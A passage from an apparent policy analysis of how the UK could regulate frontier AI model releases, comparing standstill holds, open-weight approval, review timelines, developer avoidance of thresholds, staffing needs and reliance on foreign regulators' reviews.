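Only the hosted model under the open-weight rule reaches the public. How long it stays on sale depends on the legal test for a hold. If reasonable suspicion is enough, the regulator can suspend the model on day 25. If the regulator needs proof, customers will have the model for another 20 days.

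Now suppose the testers are overworked and nobody extends the wait. On day 30, both launches become lawful because the regulator has not responded. When the tests confirm the danger on day 45, both models have been available for 15 days. The regulator can still use a hold to remove the hosted model, but it can do almost nothing about the weights. Under the open-weight rule, the weights would have stayed unpublished for as long as the regulator stayed silent.

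The comparison changes if both models turn out to be harmless. If the regulator extends the wait on day 25 and clears the models on day 45, both developers launch 31 days late, instead of 16 days late without the extension. The open-weight rule does not delay the hosted developer, but the other developer still launches 31 days late.

Parliament could combine the two designs by applying the extendable wait to hosted models and requiring approval for open-weight models. In this example, neither dangerous model would reach the public if the regulator extended the wait. If the regulator forgot to extend it, only the hosted model would reach the public, and the regulator could still withdraw it. The drawback is that developers could no longer launch hosted models without waiting.

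### Would a short wait stay short?

The investment regime gives some reason to doubt it. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call in a notified acquisition, but that period starts only when they accept the filing. Clifford Chance reports that acceptance of a compulsory notification took 11 working days on average, up from seven the year before. When officials did call in one of these acquisitions, they took a median of 29 of the 30 days.

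The statutory clock also stops whenever officials ask for information, which Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* finds they are doing more often. For notifications that ended in a final order, the median time from filing to order was 122 working days, almost six months, compared with 99 on the statutory clock.

Those long waits affect a small minority of acquisitions, since more than 95% of filings are cleared without further review, according to Paul, Weiss. But frontier models are harder to clear quickly. If every model raises some unresolved question, a cautious official can justify extending every wait, which in practice turns a 30-day rule into a 60-day rule.

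A statute could start the review period on the day of filing and allow an extension only for a named test that the regulator has begun and can't finish in time. Lack of staff would not justify an extension. However, a regulator that runs out of time under a firm limit may refuse a model it would have cleared a week later.

### Avoiding the stricter track

Developers will know what to stay below with any narrow class. If the class is defined by training compute, they can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, as they already do for commercial reasons. Belfield assumed that compute would continue to drive progress, and acknowledged that significant improvements in algorithms would make the scheme much less compelling.

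Lists also go out of date. Ministers consulted on new definitions of the investment regime's sensitive sectors in October 2025, and by July 2026 they had not set a date for the changes. Frontier developers would release several generations of models during a similar delay.

A developer could also avoid the open-weight rule by giving its weights to thousands of "partners" under licence and calling this private supply, or by selling copies that run on customers' own computers. The law could prevent this by requiring approval for any release after which the developer can no longer switch off every copy, whatever the developer calls the release.

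A call-in power gives developers less reason to keep a model outside the mandatory class, because the model can still face a review. It may also encourage companies to notify voluntarily. The investment regime received 147 voluntary notifications in the latest year, partly because clearance removes the risk of a call-in for the next five years. An AI regulator could not safely offer the same certainty, so developers near the boundary would have less reason to notify. Parliament would do better to require notification from a wider group of developers than the group that needs approval.

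### Do two tracks need more staff?

A mixed regime needs reviewers for the clearance track and people on call for the standstill track. The earlier staffing estimates were about 40 testers for full pre-clearance, based on 36 reviews a year, and 27 people for a standstill power with a third of the models tested.

If 12 of the 36 cases involve open weights and need a full review, and the regulator tests a third of the other 24, it would do 20 reviews a year. Three teams of eight could handle these without long queues, and adding 11 duty staff brings the total to 35 people. On these assumptions, the open-weight rule needs more staff than a pure standstill power but slightly fewer than full pre-clearance. The extendable wait would save less, because the regulator would have to look at every model before its waiting period ended.

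More filings can also slow a regulator. Notifications under the investment regime rose from 1,143 to 1,324 in a year, and A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* notes that acceptance took longer as volumes grew. In the United States, Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. AISI is much better funded, but a second track would still need the same testers as its research.

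### Could the UK rely on another country's review?

Britain could save staff and time by accepting work that a foreign regulator has already done. A model that had passed a 30-day American review, for example, would not have to wait for another review in Britain. Caputo and colleagues recommend relying on credible assurances from foreign authorities where possible, while keeping a power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK, which would include foreign developers but limit the power to serious cases.

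The proposal dates from December 2024, when the government was working on a frontier AI bill that never appeared. Two years later, it is hard to find a suitable authority whose approval Britain could accept. The United States has the strongest claim, since most of the leading closed models are American, but its review framework is unpublished and, as Conner points out, might stop developers from sharing models with Britain. It also reportedly exempts American open-weight models, for which a British regulator would most want a second opinion. The EU does not clear models before launch, so it has no approval for Britain to accept, although the safety reports that developers give the Commission would be useful evidence. China's reviews focus on the content of models' answers.

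Even a good foreign review can miss dangers. If American reviewers find 70% of them and British reviewers, working independently, find 70% of those that remain, together they find 91%. The real benefit of a second review would be smaller, because testers in both countries use similar methods and would tend to miss the same things.

The emergency power would make up only part of the difference. Ministers can use it only if somebody notices the emergency, so AISI would have to keep testing some models itself. The power would also need to allow short holds on reasonable suspicion.

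Britain could also rely on a foreign regulator's evidence without accepting its decision. For example, the normal 30-day wait could fall to 10 days if the regulator shared its full test results, and return to 30 if it stopped sharing them. American developers would then have a commercial reason to want their government to keep sharing. If a rule like this had been in place when the White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026, the British wait for the affected models would have lengthened automatically, without ministers having to start a dispute with Washington.
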